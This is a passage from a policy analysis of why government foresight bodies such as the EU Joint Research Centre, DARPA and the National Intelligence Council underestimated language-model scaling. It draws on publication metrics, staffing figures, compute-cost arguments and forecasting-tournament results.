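Eulaerts and colleagues calculated activeness, the share of a concept's publications that are recent, for the last two, three and five years. A concept with 200 publications, 180 of them from the last three years, has a three-year activeness of 90%. If the number of publications on a topic has grown by a constant factor g every year for a long time, its three-year activeness is about 1 − 1/g³, or 88% for a topic that doubles every year and 42% for one that grows by 20% a year. Activeness therefore largely measures how fast the number of papers is growing.

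Staff then removed false alarms, such as spelling mistakes, conference names and concepts with fewer than five publications. They also rejected sets of publications that had too little in common, based on a software comparison of the vocabulary in each pair of documents. For the most promising concepts, they refined the search by hand, added patents and EU-funded research projects, and checked whether an apparently new technology was an old one with a new name. Experts at the European Medicines Agency picked out the most relevant signals in medicine, health and biotechnology. Eulaerts and colleagues did not credit any comparable body for AI.

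### What the three lists contain

| List | Publications searched | Search carried out | Signals | Entries closest to language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1996–2018 | May to August 2019 | 256 | Long short-term memory networks, generative adversarial networks, algorithmic journalism |
| 2020 | 1996–2020 | January to March 2021 | 75, plus 4 clusters | Pointer-generator networks, text-to-image synthesis, a cluster on neural networks |
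| 2021 | 1996–2021 | January to March 2022 | 93 | Health chatbots, fake news detection, green AI |

The first list appeared in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019). It has ten entries on neural networks, none of them on transformers. It omits GPT, BERT (the transformer language model Google introduced in October 2018) and language models in general. It includes long short-term memory networks, which transformers were replacing in language work, but presents them as a tool for recognising handwriting and speech. Its entry on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic imitations of their training data, mentions prose along with images, music and speech.

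The most surprising entry is algorithmic journalism, the automated production of news. Eulaerts and colleagues expected that most articles "will be written by these algorithms within 5 to 10 years". Officials are said to avoid predictions this specific and checkable. They placed the entry among the social sciences, far from the entries on neural networks, and did not explain what would make the algorithms good enough. The entry reaches step 2 on the four-step scale.

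Release delay affected this list most visibly. Its data ended on 31 December 2018, according to the follow-up by Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues (2020), *Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2019*. OpenAI announced GPT-2 six weeks later, so the data could not include it, even though GPT-2 had been public for three months when the JRC began its search in May 2019.

The 2020 list has more about generated content. It includes deepfakes, pointer-generator networks, which summarise text, and text-to-image synthesis, an early and accurate choice. OpenAI presented DALL·E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021, while the JRC was carrying out its search. DALL·E was a smaller version of GPT-3 trained on images as well as text, but Eulaerts and colleagues, following the literature, credited progress in text-to-image synthesis mainly to an older technique, generative adversarial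 networks.

The written text of the 2020 list does not mention transformers, BERT, GPT or language models. However, Eulaerts and colleagues found so many signals about neural networks that they combined them into a cluster and named only the most relevant in a graphic, without describing them. If BERT or another transformer is among those names, the list would be on step 2 for language models, but not on step 3, since the graphic does not describe what happens when a model grows. In their commentary on the cluster, Eulaerts and colleagues discuss how widely researchers in other fields had adopted neural networks, which they interpreted as a possible sign of maturity.

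The 2021 list has no such cluster. Eulaerts and colleagues wrote that they had again detected numerous signals related to neural networks, but that these "have not been considered for the purpose of this report". The text does not mention transformers, BERT, GPT or language models. The entry on health chatbots is about privacy, patients' acceptance and automated diagnosis. Green AI is the closest topic to scaling, because it partly concerns reducing the resources that AI systems consume, which matters more as the systems grow. Brown and colleagues put "few-shot" learning, the ability to learn from a handful of examples, in the title of the GPT-3 paper, but the list includes it only for detecting objects in images.

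### Detected but left out

This omission considerably weakens the argument that the literature came too late. GPT-3 was new in 2020, so nearly all the publications that mentioned it by the end of 2021 were recent, and its activeness must have been close to 100%. More than five publications almost certainly mentioned it. The software therefore probably detected GPT-3 or a related term, and staff probably set it aside with the other neural network signals. If so, the literature was available in time and the JRC chose not to use it.

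The introduction to the 2021 list gives 2020 as the last year of data, while the method chapter gives December 2021. The method chapter is more reliable because it describes calculations that use publications from 2021. If the introduction were correct, GPT-3 might have had too few publications to be noticed, but BERT would still have had more than two years to accumulate them.

The JRC had a defensible reason to leave neural networks out of the 2021 list, although it did not state one. The subject was already enormous, and a list of weak signals is meant to direct readers to things they have not heard of. Language models could thus go from too new for the database to too familiar for the list without ever getting an entry. The JRC did make exceptions for strong signals, however. Eulaerts and colleagues included clinical outcomes from ordinary medical practice because the European Medicines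 Agency thought the topic very important, but nobody seems to have made the same case for language models.

The field's ambiguous vocabulary may also have been a problem for the software. "Transformer" is an old word in electrical engineering, and GPT is also an abbreviation for a liver enzyme. A search for either term since 1996 would find many old papers, which lower the term's activeness, and a mixture of subjects, which the JRC's filters were designed to reject. More specific terms such as "GPT-3" would mostly avoid this problem.

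An entry might not have changed much anyway. For the 2019 list, Joanny and colleagues studied what the signals meant for Europe, mainly by looking at which countries produced the papers and patents. They found a risk of technological dependency in 98 of the 256 signals, and counted neural networks among the subjects in which Europe was vulnerable. Their analysis was useful for research policy, but it did not cover what the networks might be able to do in five years. The JRC planned to ask experts about the signals' wider effects later.

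### New subjects and growing quantities

Even with an instantly updated database, this method would have trouble detecting scaling, because activeness counts publications and scaling changes the size of the models described in them. Brown and colleagues reported eight models of very different sizes in one paper, which adds one to the count, just as a paper about a single small model would.

Larger models were also still called "language models", a term researchers had used in speech recognition for decades and that had a long publication record by 2020. If a government had searched only for unfamiliar terms, it would have had no reason to look at this one again.

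The JRC's method can still find an old technology that suddenly becomes popular. Long short-term memory networks date from 1997, and Eulaerts and colleagues wrote that robocasting, a form of 3D printing, was not new. In both cases, the number of papers increased. As the largest language models became more expensive to train, fewer organisations could train them, so the number of papers describing such work could stay small while the models improved a great deal.

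Three other indicators would have shown the growth directly:

- **Training compute:** this grew about 40,000-fold between the original transformer and GPT-3.
- **Parameters:** GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.
- **Cost per model:** analysts could estimate this from the number of operations. If a chip performs 30 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour, training GPT-3 would cost about $4.4 million.

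These numbers would have fitted in a small spreadsheet. The first two show what developers had done, and the third shows whether they could afford to continue. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, a small sum for a major technology company, so there was little reason to expect cost to stop growth there. To estimate what the extra compute would achieve, an analyst would also have needed the scaling laws or each model's results on the same test.

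Delay matters less for a long, steady trend than for a single result. A foresight team that first read about GPT-3 in 2022 was too late to anticipate it, but one that read OpenAI's 2018 figures on compute a year late could still have extended the curve and expected much larger training runs. By mid-2020, a team could also have used the scaling law to extrapolate the loss, and the law was nearly as useful a few months after publication as when it was new.

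Eulaerts and colleagues came close to proposing this kind of monitoring. They charted each group of signals on four axes: activeness, number of articles, number of patents, and number of years in which publications on the subject had appeared. They suggested that software might one day track changes in the shapes on these charts and raise an alarm. But all four axes describe documents, so the alarm would go off when more people wrote about a technology, whether or not the technology had improved.

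Activeness is a good measure for discovering subjects in a broad scan, because counting papers works for every subject and requires no prior idea of what matters. A defender of the JRC could add that nobody can track the right quantity for nearly eight million concepts, since it might be energy stored per kilogram for a battery and cost per watt for a solar cell. But this does not explain why nobody measured the growth of AI models after the scan had found the subject. Neural networks were on the JRC's list in 2019, and OpenAI had told policymakers in May 2018 which number to watch. Collecting that number from papers and company announcements would have required staff who understood them.

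### Information outside the journals

Officials could have learned about GPT-2 without reading a journal, because newspapers reported on it in February 2019 and OpenAI's announcement was free to read. A foresight body that insisted on reviewed evidence could still have mentioned GPT-2 as a company's unconfirmed claim, which would have fit the label "weak signal".

Public bodies could also work faster when they thought a result was important. The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* cited a DeepMind result that was at most about two months old at publication, and the National Intelligence Council made a late addition on Covid-19 vaccines to *Global Trends 2040*.

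Covid-19 also shows how quickly peer-reviewed literature can appear. In data ending in December 2020, when the virus had been known for about a year, Eulaerts and colleagues found 106 signals related to it, comprising more than 35,000 publications. Journals sped up their reviews for the pandemic and a huge number of scientists switched to studying it, so nobody could expect the same for language models. But the figures show that publication delay depends partly on how urgent researchers and editors think a subject is.

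Delay therefore excuses some reports more than others. It largely excuses the JRC's 2019 list, since the data ended before GPT-2 and within three months of BERT's release. For the 2020 list, delay can explain the absence of GPT-3, but not of transformers or BERT, if they were missing from the neural network cluster. It does not excuse the 2021 list, which the JRC compiled almost two years after the GPT-3 paper. *Global Trends 2040* has the weakest excuse, because it could draw on any source, including ten months of writing about GPT-3.

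### The list of 2024

The JRC published its latest list after language models had become famous. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) reported 221 signals detected during 2024, sorted into twelve groups. AI and machine learning, which the JRC had excluded from its search for weak signals three years earlier, now had its own group and chapter. The JRC also now searched patents as well as publications, and the report mentioned large language models as one of the tools that can help to detect signals.

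The release delay grew from a year or less for the first three lists to at least 18 months for the 2024 list, whose publications end in June 2023. Eulaerts and colleagues acknowledged that information technology may mature faster than fields such as quantum technology or engineering, but they used the same cut-off for all of them. When the 2024 list was released, its newest papers on AI described systems from early 2023 at best.

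They also still used activeness to measure novelty. They added more detail about who publishes and patents each technology, and found that Europe specialises to some degree in AI and machine learning, though less than China. That result comes from counting documents, so a region that published a large share of the world's papers on language models would have the same position in these figures whether it had trained several of the largest models or none.

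## The view that governments lacked machine learning staff

On this view, governments employed too few people who understood neural networks. The Joint Research Centre's software could count papers on neural networks, but working out how fast the networks were growing required someone with that understanding. Outside panels could only partly make up for the shortage, because they answered the questions officials asked them, while staff could raise papers that nobody had asked about.

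### What specialists could have done

A specialist could have read the GPT-3 preprint in the week it appeared, worked out the training compute and compared it with the figures in OpenAI's 2018 post. The specialist would also have noticed the weaknesses acknowledged in the paper.

A specialist could also have checked part of the scaling law directly. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. A chip that performs 30 trillion operations a second would finish in about 11 hours, and at $1.50 an hour the run would cost about $17. A ministry could have trained several models of this size and smaller for less than $100, not counting salaries and failed attempts, and seen whether the error fell as OpenAI claimed.

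Such an experiment would have helped officials decide how far to trust OpenAI's reports on its own product, though they could not have been certain that the results would hold for a model a thousand times larger. Without it, they could only accept the company's word, reject it or ask somebody else.

### The proposal of Whittlestone and Clark

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, an August 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments should build this capacity themselves. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that progress in AI had repeatedly surprised governments, and that convening experts was "too ad-hoc and slow". They accepted that a special panel can be the best source on a new subject, but thought officials would often need continuous monitoring to know when to call one.

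They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. A government that had tested GPT-2 once would have learned that the model was unreliable, but it would have needed to run the same tests on GPT-2's successors to learn how quickly they were improving.

The table lists some of the measurements they proposed, with an estimate of what each would have shown about language models by the time they wrote.

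| Measurement | Probable result for language models by August 2021 |
|---|---|
| Number of papers on each subject | Growing interest, but nothing about the size of the models |
| Scores on shared tests | Steady gains, with no explanation |
| Compute behind each new capability, calculated from papers | Growth of about 40,000-fold from the original transformer to GPT-3 |
| Money spent on the largest training runs | A few million dollars, which large companies could easily exceed |
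| Who controls the talent, data and chips | A short list of companies able to train something larger |
| Use of AI for particular tasks in the economy | Some use in search engines, little in offices |

Whittlestone and Clark understood why compute mattered. They cited the scaling laws as a sign that some progress is predictable, and compared them with Moore's law, the long-standing pattern of improvement in chips. They suggested that governments watch where companies were using large amounts of compute, because the amount used for a language model relates directly to its potential for benefit and harm.

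Whittlestone and Clark suggested eight pilot projects, none of which singled out language models. Their subjects included gaps in data sets, weaknesses in computer vision and the abilities of industrial robots. The closest pilot would have tracked who controlled talent, data and compute, mainly to show policymakers whom they might need to regulate. Whittlestone and Clark wanted each pilot to meet a clear demand from policymakers because they feared that a government might set up a measurement body and then ignore it. This was sensible, but few policymakers were asking about language models in 2021, so the first pilots would probably have covered subjects that already worried policymakers.

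One of their examples also suggests that governments had more expertise than the staffing argument implies. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than 100 facial recognition systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. The US government evidently had people who could evaluate machine learning systems, and had assigned them to work on facial recognition.

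### One researcher in a department of 1,500

The best staffing figures come from Britain in 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that June to lead the government's new AI taskforce, based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April. The report also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right".

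In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), taken by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, Hogarth described asking people to join the public sector when private employers were offering ten times as much. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Turing Institute, said that when she worked in a government department, people who understood the subject were hard to find, especially quickly.

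These figures cover only one department, and leave out the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the data science team in the prime minister's office. The term "frontier AI researcher" also excludes many competent data scientists. Hogarth was reporting on his own recruitment, so he had a reason to stress the low starting point. The count dates from 2023, but the British government is unlikely to have had many such researchers in 2020 and then lost nearly all of them.

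Recruitment was then fast. After 11 weeks Hogarth had 10 researchers with more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the team's combined experience at 150 years by the end of October. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had hired over 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

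The government went from one specialist to 10 in 11 weeks, so the earlier shortage was probably partly a matter of priorities. Hogarth had a mandate from the prime minister and a budget of £100 million, and he was recruiting after ChatGPT had made the work look urgent. A minister in 2019 who saw no need for language model specialists would not have asked for them, and without them would have been less likely to learn why they were needed. The shortage may therefore have both resulted from the underweighting of scaling and helped to prolong it.

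Hiring specialists doesn't ensure that their knowledge reaches the rest of government. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member of the AI Council, told the Communications and Digital Committee that an organisation can spread its experts among the teams that do the daily work, or put them in a central group. He thought a central group absorbs deep technical knowledge faster but struggles to pass it on. If a government had put its machine learning specialists in a central group, a separate foresight unit might have kept writing about AI much as before.

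Hogarth's findings also fit Whittlestone and Clark's prediction that if governments did not measure AI, private interests would fund measurement that served their own purposes. He told the Lords that OpenAI and DeepMind had made earnest efforts to assess the safety of their own systems, but that companies could not go on "marking their own homework".

### DARPA and the three waves of AI

The staffing argument does not easily explain DARPA, which had a great deal of expertise and still stressed the limits of the methods behind language models. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Prabhakar from her time as the agency's director, lists programmes on speech from 1971, neural networks from 1991 and deep learning from 2010. Her chart of investments in language processing also names the Baidu research group that later published the early measurements of scaling.

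DARPA divided AI into three waves. John Launchbury, who directed its information office, explained them in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

| Wave | Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Experts write rules, as in tax software | Reasoning about narrow problems | Cannot learn, and copes badly with the natural world |
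| Statistical learning | Engineers train models on large data sets | Perception, classification and prediction | Little reasoning or sense of context |
| Contextual adaptation | Systems build models that explain what they observe | Would learn from a few examples and give reasons | Mostly still to be built |

Language models belong to the second wave. Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", because they usually do well but sometimes produce something bizarre. He thought they could not carry knowledge from one domain to another and needed far too much data. A program might need 50,000 to 100,000 examples to learn to recognise handwriting, while a child needs one or two.

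In line with this view, DARPA (2018) announced in September 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on a campaign called AI Next, with over 20 programmes intended to push AI beyond the second wave. Its director at the time, Steven Walker, said that a machine's training had to cover every eventuality, which was "ultimately impossible". In another document, DARPA called collecting, labelling and checking data for such systems "prohibitively costly".

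These were fair criticisms of the image classifiers of the day, and all were made before GPT-2. But the point about labelling does not apply to language models, which learn from unlabelled text. GPT-3 could also take up some new tasks from a few examples in its input, which Launchbury had expected of the third wave. It still had to be trained on 300 billion tokens first, but OpenAI did this once, and users did not have to repeat it for each new task.

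DARPA's account has held up only partly since then. Launchbury's remark about unreliability describes chatbots well, and Lawrence told the Lords in 2023 that it was still unclear whether developers could stop language models from making things up. Launchbury's claim that the second wave offered no new way to apply knowledge across domains has held up poorly. In March 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023), Matt Turek of DARPA still placed ChatGPT in the second wave and said he had seen no successful third-wave system. He was arguably right by DARPA's definitions, but if so, the second wave had gone much further than those definitions suggested it could.

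DARPA's own projects show the change. Launchbury had credited first-wave methods with finding software vulnerabilities in an earlier DARPA contest. By March 2024, the agency was running another contest in which teams used LLMs to find and fix such vulnerabilities, as Defense and Munitions reported.

DARPA can reply that it never forecast an end to progress in statistical learning. Prabhakar called the second wave "amazingly effective" and listed big data and more efficient processors among its drivers. The agency exists to fund technologies that others are not yet building, and private companies were already paying for larger neural networks, so concentrating on the limits of existing methods was a good way to choose research projects. But an official who relied on DARPA for a general picture of AI would have expected the next big advance to come from a new method, and would have had little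 reason to consider the effects of scaling up existing ones.

### The argument that compute would become unaffordable

Other specialists studied scaling itself and expected it to slow. In *AI and Compute*, which shares its title with OpenAI's 2018 post, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long the growth in training compute could last. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that had also tested GPT-3. They had expert technical advice, since Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law paper, commented on their work.

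Lohn and Musser began with OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days. At about $450 per petaflop/s-day on Google's chips, it would have cost about $450 million. After a little under 16 more doublings, or about four and a half years, the cost would exceed the annual output of the US economy. Lohn and Musser put the date at June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

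Lohn and Musser described two further limits. By the end of 2025, the trend would have required every AI chip in every data centre to work on one model for three years. Developers also had to divide large models among many chips, which then spent time exchanging results. Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters, used 4,480 chips, and each copy of it occupied 280. Lohn and Musser thought that managing this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

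They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, and suspected it already had. A trillion-parameter model of the usual design would have needed only about 42,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly 4% of what the trend predicted for the end of 2021. They expected future progress to come more from better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute.

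The calculation was sound, but it ruled out only one very steep rate of growth in compute, and models could still grow much larger at a slower rate. Lohn and Musser themselves estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million to train, and that one with 100 trillion parameters would cost just over $2 billion, which they considered well within a country's means. If compute grew fourfold a year instead of the 11- or 12-fold implied by the old trend, loss would still fall by about 7% a year under the scaling law instead of 11 or 12%, so more than half of the annual improvement would remain for as long as the law held.

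Later evidence supports their forecast of a slowdown, though a hurried reader might have underestimated how much models would still grow. They calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012. In September 2023 Hogarth told the Lords that the compute available to a model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. If the two figures are comparable, compute grew more than 150-fold in the three years after GPT-3, whereas the old trend would have produced about 1,500-fold growth. On that basis, growth had slowed considerably, but models still used far more compute than before.

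Lohn and Musser also suggested that OpenAI might have turned from building a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for particular products. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told the same Lords committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to train and develop. Lohn and Musser had estimated $200 million for a model they called GPT-4, though they had to guess its size.

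The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), another think tank, estimated that effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. It thought private companies could pay for this within expected limits on cost and hardware. CSET remained more cautious. Its *Summary of Scaling AI* described slower growth in compute and limited demand for the largest models. In the full paper, CSET still expected gains from greater scale, but with sharply diminishing returns. Increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had raised the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%.

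A foresight unit that employed someone with Lohn's or Musser's skills would almost certainly have covered language models in its reports. But that person might also have advised ministers that the period of rapid growth was ending, so the government might still have expected too little from the models.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates

AISI offers a later test, since it has the staff that governments lacked before 2022. It estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 its researchers estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 they revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In May 2026 they reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially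 exceeded both trends.

At the estimated doubling time of 8 months, task length grows 2.8-fold in a year and 8-fold in two. At the estimate of 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in a year and about 34-fold in two. A department that had based a two-year plan on the 8-month estimate would have prepared for systems able to handle tasks less than a quarter as long as the 4.7-month estimate implied, and the 4.7-month estimate soon looked too slow as well.

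AISI's researchers were measuring past growth, so this was not strictly a failed forecast. The estimates also depend on the test conditions and the starting date. The February figure counts tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Lyptus Research, a private group that used a similar method, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Including more past data gives a steadier estimate, but also a longer doubling time when growth is speeding up.

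AISI did not claim that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had established a new, faster trend, since two models are little evidence of a trend. Its tests also cover a narrow set of cyber tasks. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments still need better ways to track AI capabilities and notes that standard tests often miss important capabilities.

The institute's staff still underestimated the pace of improvement, but they had a numerical estimate that new results could prove wrong, and they revised it after three months. *Global Trends 2040* contained no comparable estimate for language models, and its publisher issued a new report only every four years.

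## The view that nearly everyone missed it

AISI's researchers had the job of measuring the progress of AI systems and still underestimated it. If specialists with good data can make that mistake, perhaps nobody should have expected more from a foresight unit in 2020, and its silence needs no explanation specific to government. This defence is easier to test than most of the other explanations, because researchers and professional forecasters outside government put dates and probabilities on their expectations.

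### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

A year before the transformer appeared, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied, most of them academics. For each milestone, they combined the answers and reported the date by which the group as a whole gave AI a 50% chance of success.

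| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with internet access | about 2023 |
| Translate most texts as well as an untrained person who is fluent in both languages | 2024 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | about 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 |
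| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest | about 2050 |

The field was evidently paying attention to language. Before anyone had built a large language model, these researchers expected machines to translate, write simple programs and earn good marks for essays within about ten years. Their forecasts may even have been slightly too late, since the Council of Economic Advisers was already using essay writing as an example of AI in 2024. The predicted dates fall well within the period that *Global Trends 2040* covers, and the survey had been public for almost four years when the National Intelligence Council released that report.

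The survey did not suggest that these abilities might arrive together. Grace and colleagues asked about each one separately and included no milestone for a single model that could translate, write essays and answer questions without special training for each. GPT-3 was unusual because it could do this, though unevenly.

The answers also depended on the wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A separate group, asked a nearly identical question about automating every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 122 years, so an official could have cited either figure in good faith.

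### The contest of 2021

By August 2021 language models were a familiar subject in the field. That month Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Entrants gave a probability distribution instead of a single number, so Steinhardt could also check whether each result fell within the range they considered likely.

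Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 68%, both in the far tails of the forecast distributions (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress in video recognition was somewhat faster than they had predicted, and progress in recognising images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower.

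When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt originally thought was too bold. Google published a model that reached that level three years early. Steinhardt believed the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, though he acknowledged that nobody had recorded the predictions needed to prove it. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models.

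Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution entrants could draw. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range. He did not think removing the limit would have done the same for his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which worked without such limits. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Google achieved in 2022.

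The MATH result is a less reliable measure of the forecasting error than it looks, because Google published its score on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the prediction of 12.7% would have been too high. This timing doesn't affect the missed forecast for 2025.

MATH is also a poor test of beliefs about scaling alone. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms. Google gave its model extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. A forecaster could therefore have fully accepted the scaling law and still failed to predict the jump.

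### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

A larger exercise ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had an answer. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

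| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' forecasts are probably the best evidence for the defence. Foresight staff are mostly generalists, so superforecasters are a closer comparison than machine learning researchers. The superforecasters gave the outcomes about a one in ten chance, even though they had a financial incentive or a reputation to protect, could consult specialists who disagreed with them, and had two more years of evidence than anyone who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020.

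Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the program. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Even so, a few extrapolations might have helped foresight bodies, though ESPAS had warned its readers not to mistake extrapolation for foresight.

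### Forecasts since 2022

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own predictions for the following June. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH score of 69.6% was slightly below his median and the MMLU score somewhat above it. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, or slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters predicted. In their first round, the superforecasters in the Institute's tournament had given MATH scores only a 5% chance of exceeding 55% in 2024, because they had not foreseen Google's result.

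Steinhardt had judged the experts by what they said in hallway conversations. He now concluded that they could predict benchmarks fairly well if they had to write down numbers and had some reason to get them right. A government could have collected such forecasts for much less than a foresight report costs.

The problem persisted into 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so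 one or two lucky answers would change the score considerably.

The panel's next forecast of this kind also soon looked low. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year some model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

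In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. It will take much longer to find out whether the 2050 forecast is also too late. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress, as did Todd by his own account. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought that anyone who had assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. This supports Macon-Cooney and colleagues'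 complaint that governments listened too little to companies, although it concerns a period several years later.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for 2025 with the results. The forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated the score on a test of repairing real software, predicting 88% when the best model scored 80.9%. The large underestimate was on cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

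Evidence from before the large surprises is also mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed AI forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Of the 111 forecasts, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. An official who checked the record that summer would have had little reason to add a few years of progress to every AI forecast.

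### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

Forecasters had a good excuse for missing particular scores, because the scaling laws predict a model's average error but don't directly predict its score on any one task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the clearest early account of this gap, comparing it to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. A single task makes up a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change suddenly while the average error falls smoothly.

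"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers as its first example. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on MMLU. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models, doubling the size from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of working programs from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

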